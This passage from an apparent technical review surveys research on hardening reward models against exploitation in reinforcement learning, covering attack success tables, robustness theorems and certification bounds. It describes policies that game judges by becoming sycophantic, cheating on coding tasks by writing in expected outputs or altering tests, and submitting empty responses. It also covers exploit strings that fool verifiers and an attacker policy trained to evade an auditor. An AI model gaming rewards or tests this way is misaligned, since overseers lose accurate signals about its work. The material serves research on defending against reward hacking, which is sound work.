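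| Judge hardened against | Random edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps for plausible words | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Norm-bounded shifts | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
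| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Norm-bounded training slowed the edits somewhat, but less than training on inserted sentences did. Allowing larger shifts hardly helped, as random edits needed an average of 161, 148 and 168 steps at three limits spanning a sixteenfold range. But stronger training on random edits cut their success rate to 29.7%.

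Inserted sentences rarely fooled any of these judges, so the last column is weak evidence about the effect of norm-bounded training. The same experiment on models that rank search results is more informative. Inserted sentences fooled an ordinary ranking model 21% of the time, a model hardened with norm-bounded shifts 20% of the time, and a model trained on inserted sentences 0.2% of the time.

None of the judges resisted word swaps in which a language model proposed replacements that fit the context. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some of these swaps may be legitimate improvements. They also warn that a weaker search for attacks makes hardening look more effective than it is, and they demonstrated this on a document search model.

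Hardening barely reduced the judge's accuracy. On two preference benchmarks, the ordinary judge averaged 63.3%, the judge with norm-bounded training 63.3%, and the judge with all four kinds of training 62.9%. This counts against a large "robustness tax", but every judge in the table was still easy to break, and a truly robust judge might lose more accuracy.

### Policies trained on the hardened judge

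For the reinforcement learning test, Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against judges of the same size. They compared an ordinary judge with one hardened in all four ways, at medium and high strength. Each run made one pass through the prompts with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ or $0.02$.

The policies drifted less per token when they trained on a hardened judge, and least at high strength. The researchers had rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread on the initial model's responses, so a simple difference in scale doesn't explain this. But less drift is good only if quality holds up. To check, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts:

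| Policy trained on | Compared with | β | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | No reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Hardened judge, medium | No reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 57.5% | 38.4% |
| Hardened judge, medium | Policy from ordinary judge | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Hardened judge, medium | Policy from ordinary judge | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |

The advantage of the hardened judge is small but statistically significant. The policy trained on the ordinary judge was still clearly better than the model it started from, so any harm from hacking the judge did not outweigh the benefits of training. Testing whether hardening delays a collapse would require much longer runs.

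The high-strength judge predicted held-out human preferences slightly worse than the ordinary judge, yet the policies trained with it also won their comparisons. Better accuracy on ordinary responses therefore cannot explain the result, which suggests that robustness itself helped.

Tamber and colleagues never trained a policy against a judge hardened only with norm-bounded perturbations, so any of the four kinds of training could have produced the improvement. The attack results give no reason to credit the norm-bounded training in particular.

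In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) hardened a judge by training it to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. They tested it with 28 transformations, such as adding typos, wrapping text in quotation marks, or swapping the answer formats of right and wrong mathematical solutions. On chat prompts, these transformations lowered an ordinary judge's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points and the hardened judge's by 7.9, even though most of them were very different from the paraphrases used in training.

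Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave little protection. Wu and colleagues got a more favorable result, probably because they fixed their transformations in advance, while the edits in Tamber and colleagues' experiment came from a search against each particular judge. Reinforcement learning also optimizes a policy against its judge, so the less favorable result seems more relevant to it.

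Paraphrase training reduced accuracy on unaltered responses by 1.7 to 5.7 points in the four categories tested, but the hardened judge was more useful than an ordinary one for choosing among samples. Another language model preferred its picks from 64 responses, or the outputs of a model trained on its picks, in up to 59% of comparisons with results obtained using the ordinary judge. However, Wu and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and best-of-64 cannot move a policy more than 4.2 nats from the reference.

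### An attacker that makes two judges disagree

Synonym substitution is another way to perturb text without changing its meaning much. Bukharin and colleagues tested three leading judges against it, against a policy that had trained on the judge for too long, and against a policy trained to attack the judge. Human annotators decided whether the response the judge preferred was worse. The table shows how often it was, based on about 50 comparisons per entry.

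| Judge attacked | Synonym substitution | Over-optimized policy | Policy trained to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Synonyms did poorly because they barely change a response, so they seldom make the judge and a person disagree. The edits in the previous experiment succeeded far more often, partly because the search could turn a response into nonsense.

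The attacking policy learned from the scores of two judges. If $r_1$ is the score from the judge under attack, $r_2$ the score from the other judge, and $T(x)$ the average that the reference policy earns from the first judge on prompt $x$, the policy's reward was

$$\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $C$ large enough that falling below the threshold never paid. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so once a response had passed the threshold, the policy gained much more by displeasing the second judge than by pleasing the first. The attack depended on both features. Its success rate fell to 16% when the two judges had equal weight and to zero without the threshold.

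This attacker differs from both attacks that researchers usually compare. Like an ordinary policy, it samples whole responses and has no norm bound, but it gets no extra reward for quality. By contrast, even the over-optimized policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A judge hardened against the attacking policy can therefore help in ordinary training only if its robustness generalizes.

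Hardening the judge against the attacker generalized to some extent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers paired the attacker's responses, marked as rejected, with good responses from the reference policy. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the judge's training data, which required no new human labels, and repeated the process once. They then trained ordinary 8-billion-parameter policies against the hardened judge. With human preference data, these policies stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional judge. In a separate test with a gold judge, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a slower decline after the peak.

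In these short runs, policies trained with the conventional judge peaked after 50 steps in the gold-judge test and about 80 with human preference data, so a threefold delay adds only 100 to 160 steps. A simpler method, which pairs responses with answers to unrelated prompts, also made training more stable, but by less. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the judge a wider range of bad text, which doesn't require attacking it.

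Hardening did not lower average accuracy here either. The hardened judge scored 84.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 83.3% for the conventional one. It lost 1.1 points on easy chat questions and gained 2.9 on hard ones. But two rounds of attack and retraining raised the total computing time from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly between judges in some cases involving the Skywork judge, and not at all between the two Nemotron judges, so an attacker trained on one judge would do little to harden another. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the final policies worse, probably because the attacker's responses were too similar to each other.

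The method also misses any exploit that fools both judges. In the gold-judge test, the two judges trained on the same preference data in a different order, so they would tend to share any biases in it. The correlation between their disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among the reference policy's. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting strange text, but it is a poor guide to flaws in responses that look ordinary.

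### Exploits made of likely text

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for exploits that a policy might plausibly write. Their judges read a question, a solution and a reference answer, then reply "Yes" or "No". The researchers gave a language model a question, had it continue from the point where a solution would begin, and collected the most probable continuations of one to seven tokens. They kept those that made the judge approve when used in place of the whole solution.

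They measured how likely each string was by its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Their most natural strings had perplexities between 1 and 100, while strings found with gradients had perplexities between a million and 100 million. A three-token string with perplexity 100 appears once in a million samples, and one with perplexity one million appears once in $10^{18}$. A policy could find the first string in a long training run, but it would almost certainly never find the second.

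In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of questions had at least one collected string that fooled the judge. This percentage grows with the number of strings, which was often in the hundreds, but single strings could also be effective. For Qwen3-30B, "Okay," alone worked on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. The strings were much less effective when Li and colleagues appended them to a wrong solution instead. At least one string then worked on 58% of questions for Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge built on Llama, and on 23% for Qwen3-30B.

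To harden a judge, the researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were attack strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and attack strings inside plausible solutions. They then tested the judge on strings found with other families of models. For Qwen3-30B, the share of questions on which at least one string worked fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. A later search produced 3,954 new strings, and for 10% of questions at least one of these worked, so the first test had overstated the hardened judge's safety.

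The same procedure failed for Omni-Judge, where the figure rose slightly from 30.4% to 32.3%. Two kinds of string made up most of its training set. When the researchers sorted the strings into nine types and used each equally often, the figure dropped to 10.0%. In another test, ten strings covering all nine types reduced it to 4.0%, but 50 strings drawn mostly from two types raised it to 99.9%. These results each come from a single training run, but they fit the finding of Bukharin and colleagues that too many similar attacks make a judge worse.

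### Fewer collapses under a hardened judge

Li and colleagues then used Qwen3-30B as the judge for a policy with half a billion parameters. Each run had 500 steps with 16 responses per step. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 of the 8,000 responses wrongly, and did ten runs for each combination of judge and dataset:

| Dataset and judge | Collapsed runs | Wrong approvals per run (mean) | Responses with a correct answer |
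|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, ordinary judge | 5 of 10 | 655 | 15.4% |
| MATH, hardened judge | 0 of 10 | 42 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K, ordinary judge | 3 of 10 | 665 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K, hardened judge | 0 of 10 | 27 | 12.8% |

MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school ones. The number of collapses on GSM8K is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would put all three collapses among the 20 runs on a given judge 11% of the time. The number of wrong approvals on GSM8K is more convincing, because its median fell from 86 to 17, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

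Few of the exploits resembled the collected strings. The ordinary judge gave 88% of its 13,190 wrong approvals to empty responses. A policy can produce an empty response by ending its turn at once, which is easier to find by chance than a particular string of several tokens. The hardened judge wrongly approved only 74 empty responses across its 20 runs. Training it to reject short strings without content apparently also taught it to reject empty responses.

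The policy sometimes kept writing such responses even with the hardened judge. In two of the ten MATH runs, the average response still shrank to fewer than 30 words, and in one GSM8K run the policy ended up writing nothing. Hardening removed the reward for this behavior, but something else in the training could still produce it.

The comparison also lacks a judge fine-tuned only on ordinary right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues found that such examples accounted for most of the improvement in a similar judge. The same could be true here, in which case the attack strings would account for less of the improvement.

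### When static tests pick the wrong judge

Other runs by Li and colleagues show how little a test with fixed strings can reveal about training. They replaced Qwen3-30B with two specialized judges, neither of them hardened:

| Judge | Questions on which at least one string worked (MATH) | Result of training a policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
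| General-verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

General-verifier looked by far the safest in the test with fixed strings, which worked on less than 4% of questions in every dataset. But it wrongly approved about half of the 8,000 responses in each training run. This judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, and when a solution stopped before reaching an answer, the judge supplied one itself and then approved the solution. The test could not reveal this weakness because the fixed strings didn't include unfinished solutions.

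Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge contained special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and the small policy never wrote these markers. The judge rejected the empty and garbled responses that the policy did write. Because even the unhardened version did not collapse, the researchers could not test whether balancing the nine types of string helps in reinforcement learning.

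Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge. The three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrong approvals, all below the threshold for a collapse, and 85% of the responses the judge approved were correct. The more capable policy relied less on exploits but still used them. They did not train this policy against the hardened judge, so their evidence for hardening comes entirely from a very small policy that could solve few of the problems.

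Their results agree with those of Tiwari and colleagues, whose most attack-resistant judge rewarded a policy for saying almost nothing. In both cases the judge's weakness was in how it treated missing work, and attacks that add a string would not uncover it.

### Which hardening carries over

Hardening seems to help most when the judge trains on exploits like those the policy will later produce. Beigi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained policies against judges hardened with two different attackers. One judge trained on responses from the method of Bukharin and colleagues, which searches for disagreement. The other trained on responses from Beigi and colleagues' Hacker policy, which is also trained to avoid detection by the Auditor, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference.

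They measured sycophancy, meaning how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming, meaning how often it cheats on coding tasks by writing in the expected outputs or altering the tests. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
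| Ordinary judge | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary judge with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Judge hardened by disagreement | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Judge hardened on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary judge with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Both hardened judges reduced hacking, and the Hacker's responses worked better than those found through disagreement. Beigi and colleagues explain that two judges with the same biases will both overrate a sycophantic answer, so an attacker that searches for disagreement will miss it. The Hacker does not have this limitation, and its KL penalty keeps its exploits close to ordinary text, which a normal policy will explore first.

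Neither judge solved the problem, since almost a third of coding responses still involved cheating under the better one. The Auditor reduced cheating much more, because the judge's internal activity contains information about exploits that the final score leaves out. However, the Auditor needs full access to the judge, and it leaves the judge itself as exploitable as before.

Protection also carried over best between similar exploits. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the average length of padded responses from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 162 achieved by an Auditor trained on length. But the sycophancy-trained Auditor lowered gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

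Norm-bounded training has the weakest evidence of all these methods. In the ranking models, it gave modest protection against edits and almost none against inserted sentences. In reinforcement learning, it was used only once, as one of four components. Training on varied text exploits has better evidence, although most of it so far comes from small models and short runs.

A norm bound may be more useful on the judge's parameters than on a response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) calculates the smallest change to those parameters that would flip the sign of a response's advantage, so that training would make the response less likely instead of more likely. If a tiny change is enough, the method gives the response less weight in the policy's update. In tests on summarization and chatbot prompts, this reduced reward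 hacking and beat the comparison methods in most cases.

The method needs no list of edits that preserve quality, and it applies only to responses the policy has written. But it can detect only fragile judgments. If the judge overrates an exploit by a wide margin, and no small change to the judge's parameters would reverse that, the exploit keeps its full weight.

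## Which robustness theorems hold against a policy

Hardening reduced the judges' accuracy only slightly in these experiments, although theory developed for image classifiers suggests that robustness and accuracy can conflict. That theory assumes an attacker who can move each input a limited distance. Whether a theorem applies to a policy depends on how its proof uses this distance limit, and on how much of the proof still holds when the limit is on KL divergence instead.

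### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues prove the conflict for an artificial task. Each input belongs to class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The input also has $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. If $d$ is 10,000, a weak feature has a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, so by itself it is almost useless. But the noise largely cancels out in the average of all the weak features, whose sign matches the class with probability

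$$\Phi(3) = 99.87\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the means of all the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because reversing that feature takes a change of 2.

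The theorem extends this to every classifier. If a classifier misclassifies at most a fraction $\delta$ of unaltered inputs, this attacker can reduce its accuracy to $19\delta$ or less. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof compares attacked inputs with unaltered ones. An attacked input of class $+1$ whose strong feature is still $+1$ looks exactly like an unaltered input of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. An accurate classifier must assign the unaltered input to class $-1$, so it misclassifies the attacked one. Inputs that look like this make up 5% of the unaltered data and 95% of the attacked data, which gives the factor of 19.

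The norm ball matters because it lets the attacker change all 10,000 weak features at once, at no more cost than changing one.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the paper's two-feature version of the task, the attack can change an input of class $+1$ so that both its features are typical of class $-1$. A classifier that then changes its answer is arguably right. The same doubt applies to attacks that edit a response.

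### The same task under a KL limit

The following calculation is original to this report, not taken from Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose that each input is a response, with class $+1$ if it is good and $-1$ if it is bad, and that a judge has to tell the two apart. On the reference policy's responses, which developers used to test the judge, its error rate is 0.13% if it averages the weak features and 5% if it uses the strong one. Suppose also that training the policy can make any group of responses more common, including exactly those the judge gets wrong.

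By the $\log(1/p)$ rule, a policy that makes the averaging judge err every time has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/0.00135) = 6.6$ nats from the reference. For the strong-feature judge, $\log(1/0.05) = 3.0$ nats is enough. The ranking of the two judges is therefore the reverse of their ranking under perturbation. The averaging judge is also the safer one at every smaller limit:

| KL limit | Highest possible error rate, averaging judge | Highest possible error rate, strong-feature judge |
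|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.13% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 56% |
| 2 | 40% | 82% |
| 3 | 56% | 100% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 100% |

A policy could also copy the perturbation attack by writing responses whose weak features all have means of the opposite sign. Its KL divergence from the reference would be $d(2\eta)^2/2 = 18$ nats, whatever the number of features. A policy that always gets the strong feature wrong needs a divergence of only 3 nats, although with 10,000 weak features it changes the strong feature 33 times as much as the first policy changes each weak one.

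Only half of each judge's errors help a policy, because the policy gains nothing when the judge rejects a good response. Counting only the bad responses that the judge accepts adds 0.7 nats to both figures and does not change the ranking.

The numbers depend on both assumptions. If developers measured the error rates on other models' responses, the rates may be wrong for this policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives some reason for caution. Accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is for best-of-$n$ sampling. Reinforcement learning also requires high accuracy, but that is not enough, because results also depend on the training setup. The authors advise developers to reuse a top-ranked judge's recipe in their own setup instead of taking the finished model.

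The other assumption, that the policy can learn to reproduce the judge's errors, is more doubtful for the averaging judge. It errs when thousands of faint features happen to be wrong together, whereas the strong-feature judge errs whenever one feature is wrong. A policy can probably learn to make one feature wrong more easily than it can learn a faint pattern across thousands, which would widen the gap between the judges.

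The table also assumes a policy optimized to find the judge's errors, whereas ordinary training optimizes for high scores. Suppose the averaging judge's score is the average of the weak features, rescaled so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a good response by $e^6$, or about 403, which makes 99.8% of its responses good. With the strong-feature judge, the share of good responses never exceeds 95%, however weak the penalty is.

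Training a judge to resist perturbations would produce the worse judge here. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a slightly larger $\eta$, adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore the weak features and rely only on the strong one.

### When the more accurate judge is always the more robust one

The reversal is an instance of a general theorem. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider an attacker who can replace the data distribution with any other within a fixed f-divergence of the original. The f-divergences are a family of measures, including KL divergence, that compare the probabilities of each input under two distributions. They prove that if one classifier makes fewer errors than another on the original data, it also makes fewer under the worst allowed shift, unless that shift makes it err every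 time.

Such an attacker can only move probability from inputs the classifier gets right to inputs it gets wrong. How much it can move depends only on the total probability of the errors, not on which inputs they are or how close they lie to correct ones. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, accuracy on the reference policy's responses therefore cannot conflict with robustness to a KL-limited policy.

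The theorem counts errors without regard to their size, so it does not cover graded scores. Suppose one judge overrates 0.1% of the reference policy's responses by 5 points, and another overrates 5% of them by half a point. The first judge errs less often but is easier to exploit, because a policy at 3 nats can raise its average error to 2.7 points, while the second judge's average error never exceeds 0.5.

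It also gives no useful guarantee at high drift. Training runs often go well beyond 6.6 nats, where the worst allowed shift makes both judges in the table err every time.

### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, even for perturbed images. They prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after an attacker moves the input by up to $r$.

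The proof constructs a classifier that measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the shortest distance. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. Moving it by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others.

Real photographs seem to meet the condition. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest difference between training images with different labels, using the largest change to any pixel value as the distance:

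| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack limit, and the theorem requires only two times. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not meet this condition, because its normally distributed features overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong.

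Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. A conventional network got 93.8% of the test images right. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy on SVHN from 92.4% to 95.2%, while a conventional network with dropout reached 96.7%.

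Nobody has closed the gap since. In each of the four categories that Bunzel examined in 2026, the most robust model was still 4.0 to 21.0 percentage points less accurate than the best conventional model of its year. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with a conventional network of the same or a related design, only two were more accurate than their match, both by about 0.4 points. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but training methods have not produced one.

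For a judge, the condition fails under any distance that counts changed words, because a good and a bad response can differ by one word, as the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat do. A distance based on meaning might separate them, but only if it already distinguished true sentences from false ones.

Under a KL limit, a judge that makes no errors on any response the reference policy can produce also makes none on the new policy's responses, even if the classes aren't separated. But a language model can produce almost any text, so this judge would have to be right about nearly all text.

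Testing can only establish that errors are rare. If a judge is right about 3,000 random responses from the reference policy, its error rate on such responses is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the reference policy to make it err every time. Raising this minimum to 20 nats would take about 1.5 billion labeled responses with no errors.

### Certificates from random noise

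A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer cannot change within some distance of a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates for image classifiers of any size. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ for each pixel value, and the classifier gives one of two answers with probability $p > 1/2$, the answer holds within a straight-line distance of

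$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$, this radius is 1.16. Within a radius of 1, an attacker could change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Developers estimate $p$ from samples, so in practice the certificate holds only with high probability.

The noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right on 49% for any perturbation within a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best smoothed classifier was right on 44% of unaltered images and provably right on 12%.

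Cohen and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot extend beyond a ball of radius $R$, since for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same behavior under noise changes its answer. The method is therefore tied to a norm, and text has no obvious equivalent of faint pixel noise. According to *CluCERT* (2025), researchers have applied smoothing to text only to a limited extent, for example by hiding random words. CluCERT's own certificates cover substitutions of individual words. Such a guarantee protects a judge's verdict on one response against small edits, but it does not cover the different responses a policy can write.

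One step of the proof does not need a norm. Noisy copies of the original image and of the altered image form two overlapping distributions, so an answer that is very common in one cannot be too rare in the other. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* uses this step to certify an answer against every distribution within a given f-divergence. *CRFL* (2021) adapts the method to protect jointly trained models from hidden backdoors, and gives an explicit formula for KL divergence.

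For a judge, the reference policy's own sampling can take the place of the noise. If the judge errs on a share $e$ of the reference policy's responses, with $e$ below one half, it is right about most responses of any policy whose KL divergence is below

$$\frac12\log\frac{1}{4e(1-e)}.$$

This limit is 1.6 nats if the judge errs 1% of the time, 2.8 nats at 0.1%, and 6.2 nats at one in a million. For images, the certified radius at 99% corresponds to a shift of 2.7 nats in the distribution of noisy copies. The limit without a norm is lower because the attacker can choose any distribution, not just a shifted copy of the noise.

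Ono and colleagues keep the norm but apply it to the judge's parameters. They derive an exact formula for a judge that computes a list of numbers $h$ for each response and takes a weighted sum of them as its score. With $\bar h$ as the group's average of $h$, the smallest change to the weights that flips the sign of a response's advantage $A$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|}.$$

During training, the method multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on the error in the weights. A response with $\Delta = 4\varepsilon$ keeps three quarters of its influence. When $\Delta$ is below $\varepsilon$, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction. The sign of an advantage can be stable under errors in the weights and still be wrong.

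### Errors under noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use random noise to explain attacks. Suppose a linear classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies, where the noise has standard deviation $s$ per pixel value. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then exactly

$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

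With $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, because the noise affects 3,072 values at once.

Neural networks are not linear, but those Ford and colleagues tested nearly followed this relationship. In one example, a classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Adversarial training moved errors further away mostly by making them rarer under noise.

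They also give a theorem that holds for every classifier, based on a known geometric property of the normal distribution. If the error rate under noise is $\mu$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that distance is measured in a straight line, and that noise never changes an image's correct label.

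The general conclusion also holds for policies, with ordinary sampling in place of noise. If errors occur at rate $p$ among the reference policy's responses, an attacker can amplify them until the policy errs every time, which requires a drift of $\log(1/p)$ nats. As errors become rarer, this drift and the distance to the nearest error both grow slowly. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million triples the drift, from 4.6 to 13.8 nats, and roughly doubles the distance for a linear classifier, from $2.3s$ to $4.8s$.

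Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defense also measure its error rate on randomly corrupted images. The equivalent for a judge would be to draw many responses from the reference policy and measure how often the judge overrates them. Testing the judge on text with added noise would measure errors on responses that the policy may never write.

### Training a judge for shifted distributions

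If a policy shifts the distribution of responses, developers could train the judge for the worst shift they expect. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do this for shifts of limited total variation, meaning the share of probability that moves from some examples to others. If $\rho$ is the limit, $P$ the distribution of preference pairs and $Q$ a shifted version of it, they look for the judge that solves

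$$\min_r\;\max_{Q:\;\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In practice, they reweight each batch of training pairs to make the judge's loss as high as the limit allows. They trained a judge with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources. The table shows accuracy in percent:

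| Allowed shift ρ | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points up to $\rho = 0.2$ and then collapsed. The rise is about as large as the uncertainty in the two averages, and it comes mostly from reasoning, while accuracy on hard chat questions fell. A small gain is expected from the theorem by Hu and colleagues, since training for the worst shift under an f-divergence, such as total variation, favors the same yes-or-no classifier as ordinary training.

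Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the wide range of shifts the judge has to withstand. This range may do harm through the reweighting, because the worst shift takes a share $\rho$ of the weight from the easiest pairs in a batch and puts all of it on the hardest one. At $\rho = 0.4$, a single pair receives more than 40% of the weight, and if its label is wrong, the judge learns mainly from a mistake. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that this kind of training makes a classifier sensitive to outliers.

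The method worked only for shifts that are small compared with those a policy makes. In the three-response example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ moves 25% of the probability, more than $\rho = 0.2$ allows, at a KL divergence of only 0.2 nats. Like reweighting old labels, the method also cannot prepare a judge for an exploit that is missing from the dataset.

Mandal and colleagues then trained policies with these judges, reweighting each policy's training with the same $\rho$ as its judge's. The results show no clear trend. On one preference test, the policy's accuracy was 66.9% with ordinary training, 68.1% at $\rho = 0.1$, 66.2% at 0.2 and 66.4% at 1.0. The policy trained at $\rho = 1.0$ did almost as well as the one with ordinary training, even though its judge was no better than chance on RewardBench. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the judge's quality affects training,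 and it did not measure reward hacking.

### Flat optima and the distance between responses

Ackermann and colleagues take the opposite approach in their 2026 work on gradient penalties. They steer the policy toward responses that the judge is likely to score accurately, without changing the judge. Their theory connects the judge's accuracy to the flatness of the optimum that training reaches. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the average score.

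They first prove that at a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores. They then assume that true quality changes gradually, by at most $L$ points per unit of distance between responses. If two responses are within a distance $c$ of each other, their true qualities differ by at most $Lc$, so a much larger gap between their scores must be an error by the judge. If such pairs, with scores more than $K$ points apart, make up a share $P$ of all pairs the policy produces, the judge's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

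$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(Lc)\big)^2P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if true quality differs by at most 0.5 points between close responses but the judge separates them by more than 3 points in 10% of pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.02.

A flat optimum rules out this source of error but not others. If the judge overrates a whole region of similar responses by the same amount, the optimum can be flat and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the gradient's size would then be a misleading warning sign, though they have not observed such a case.

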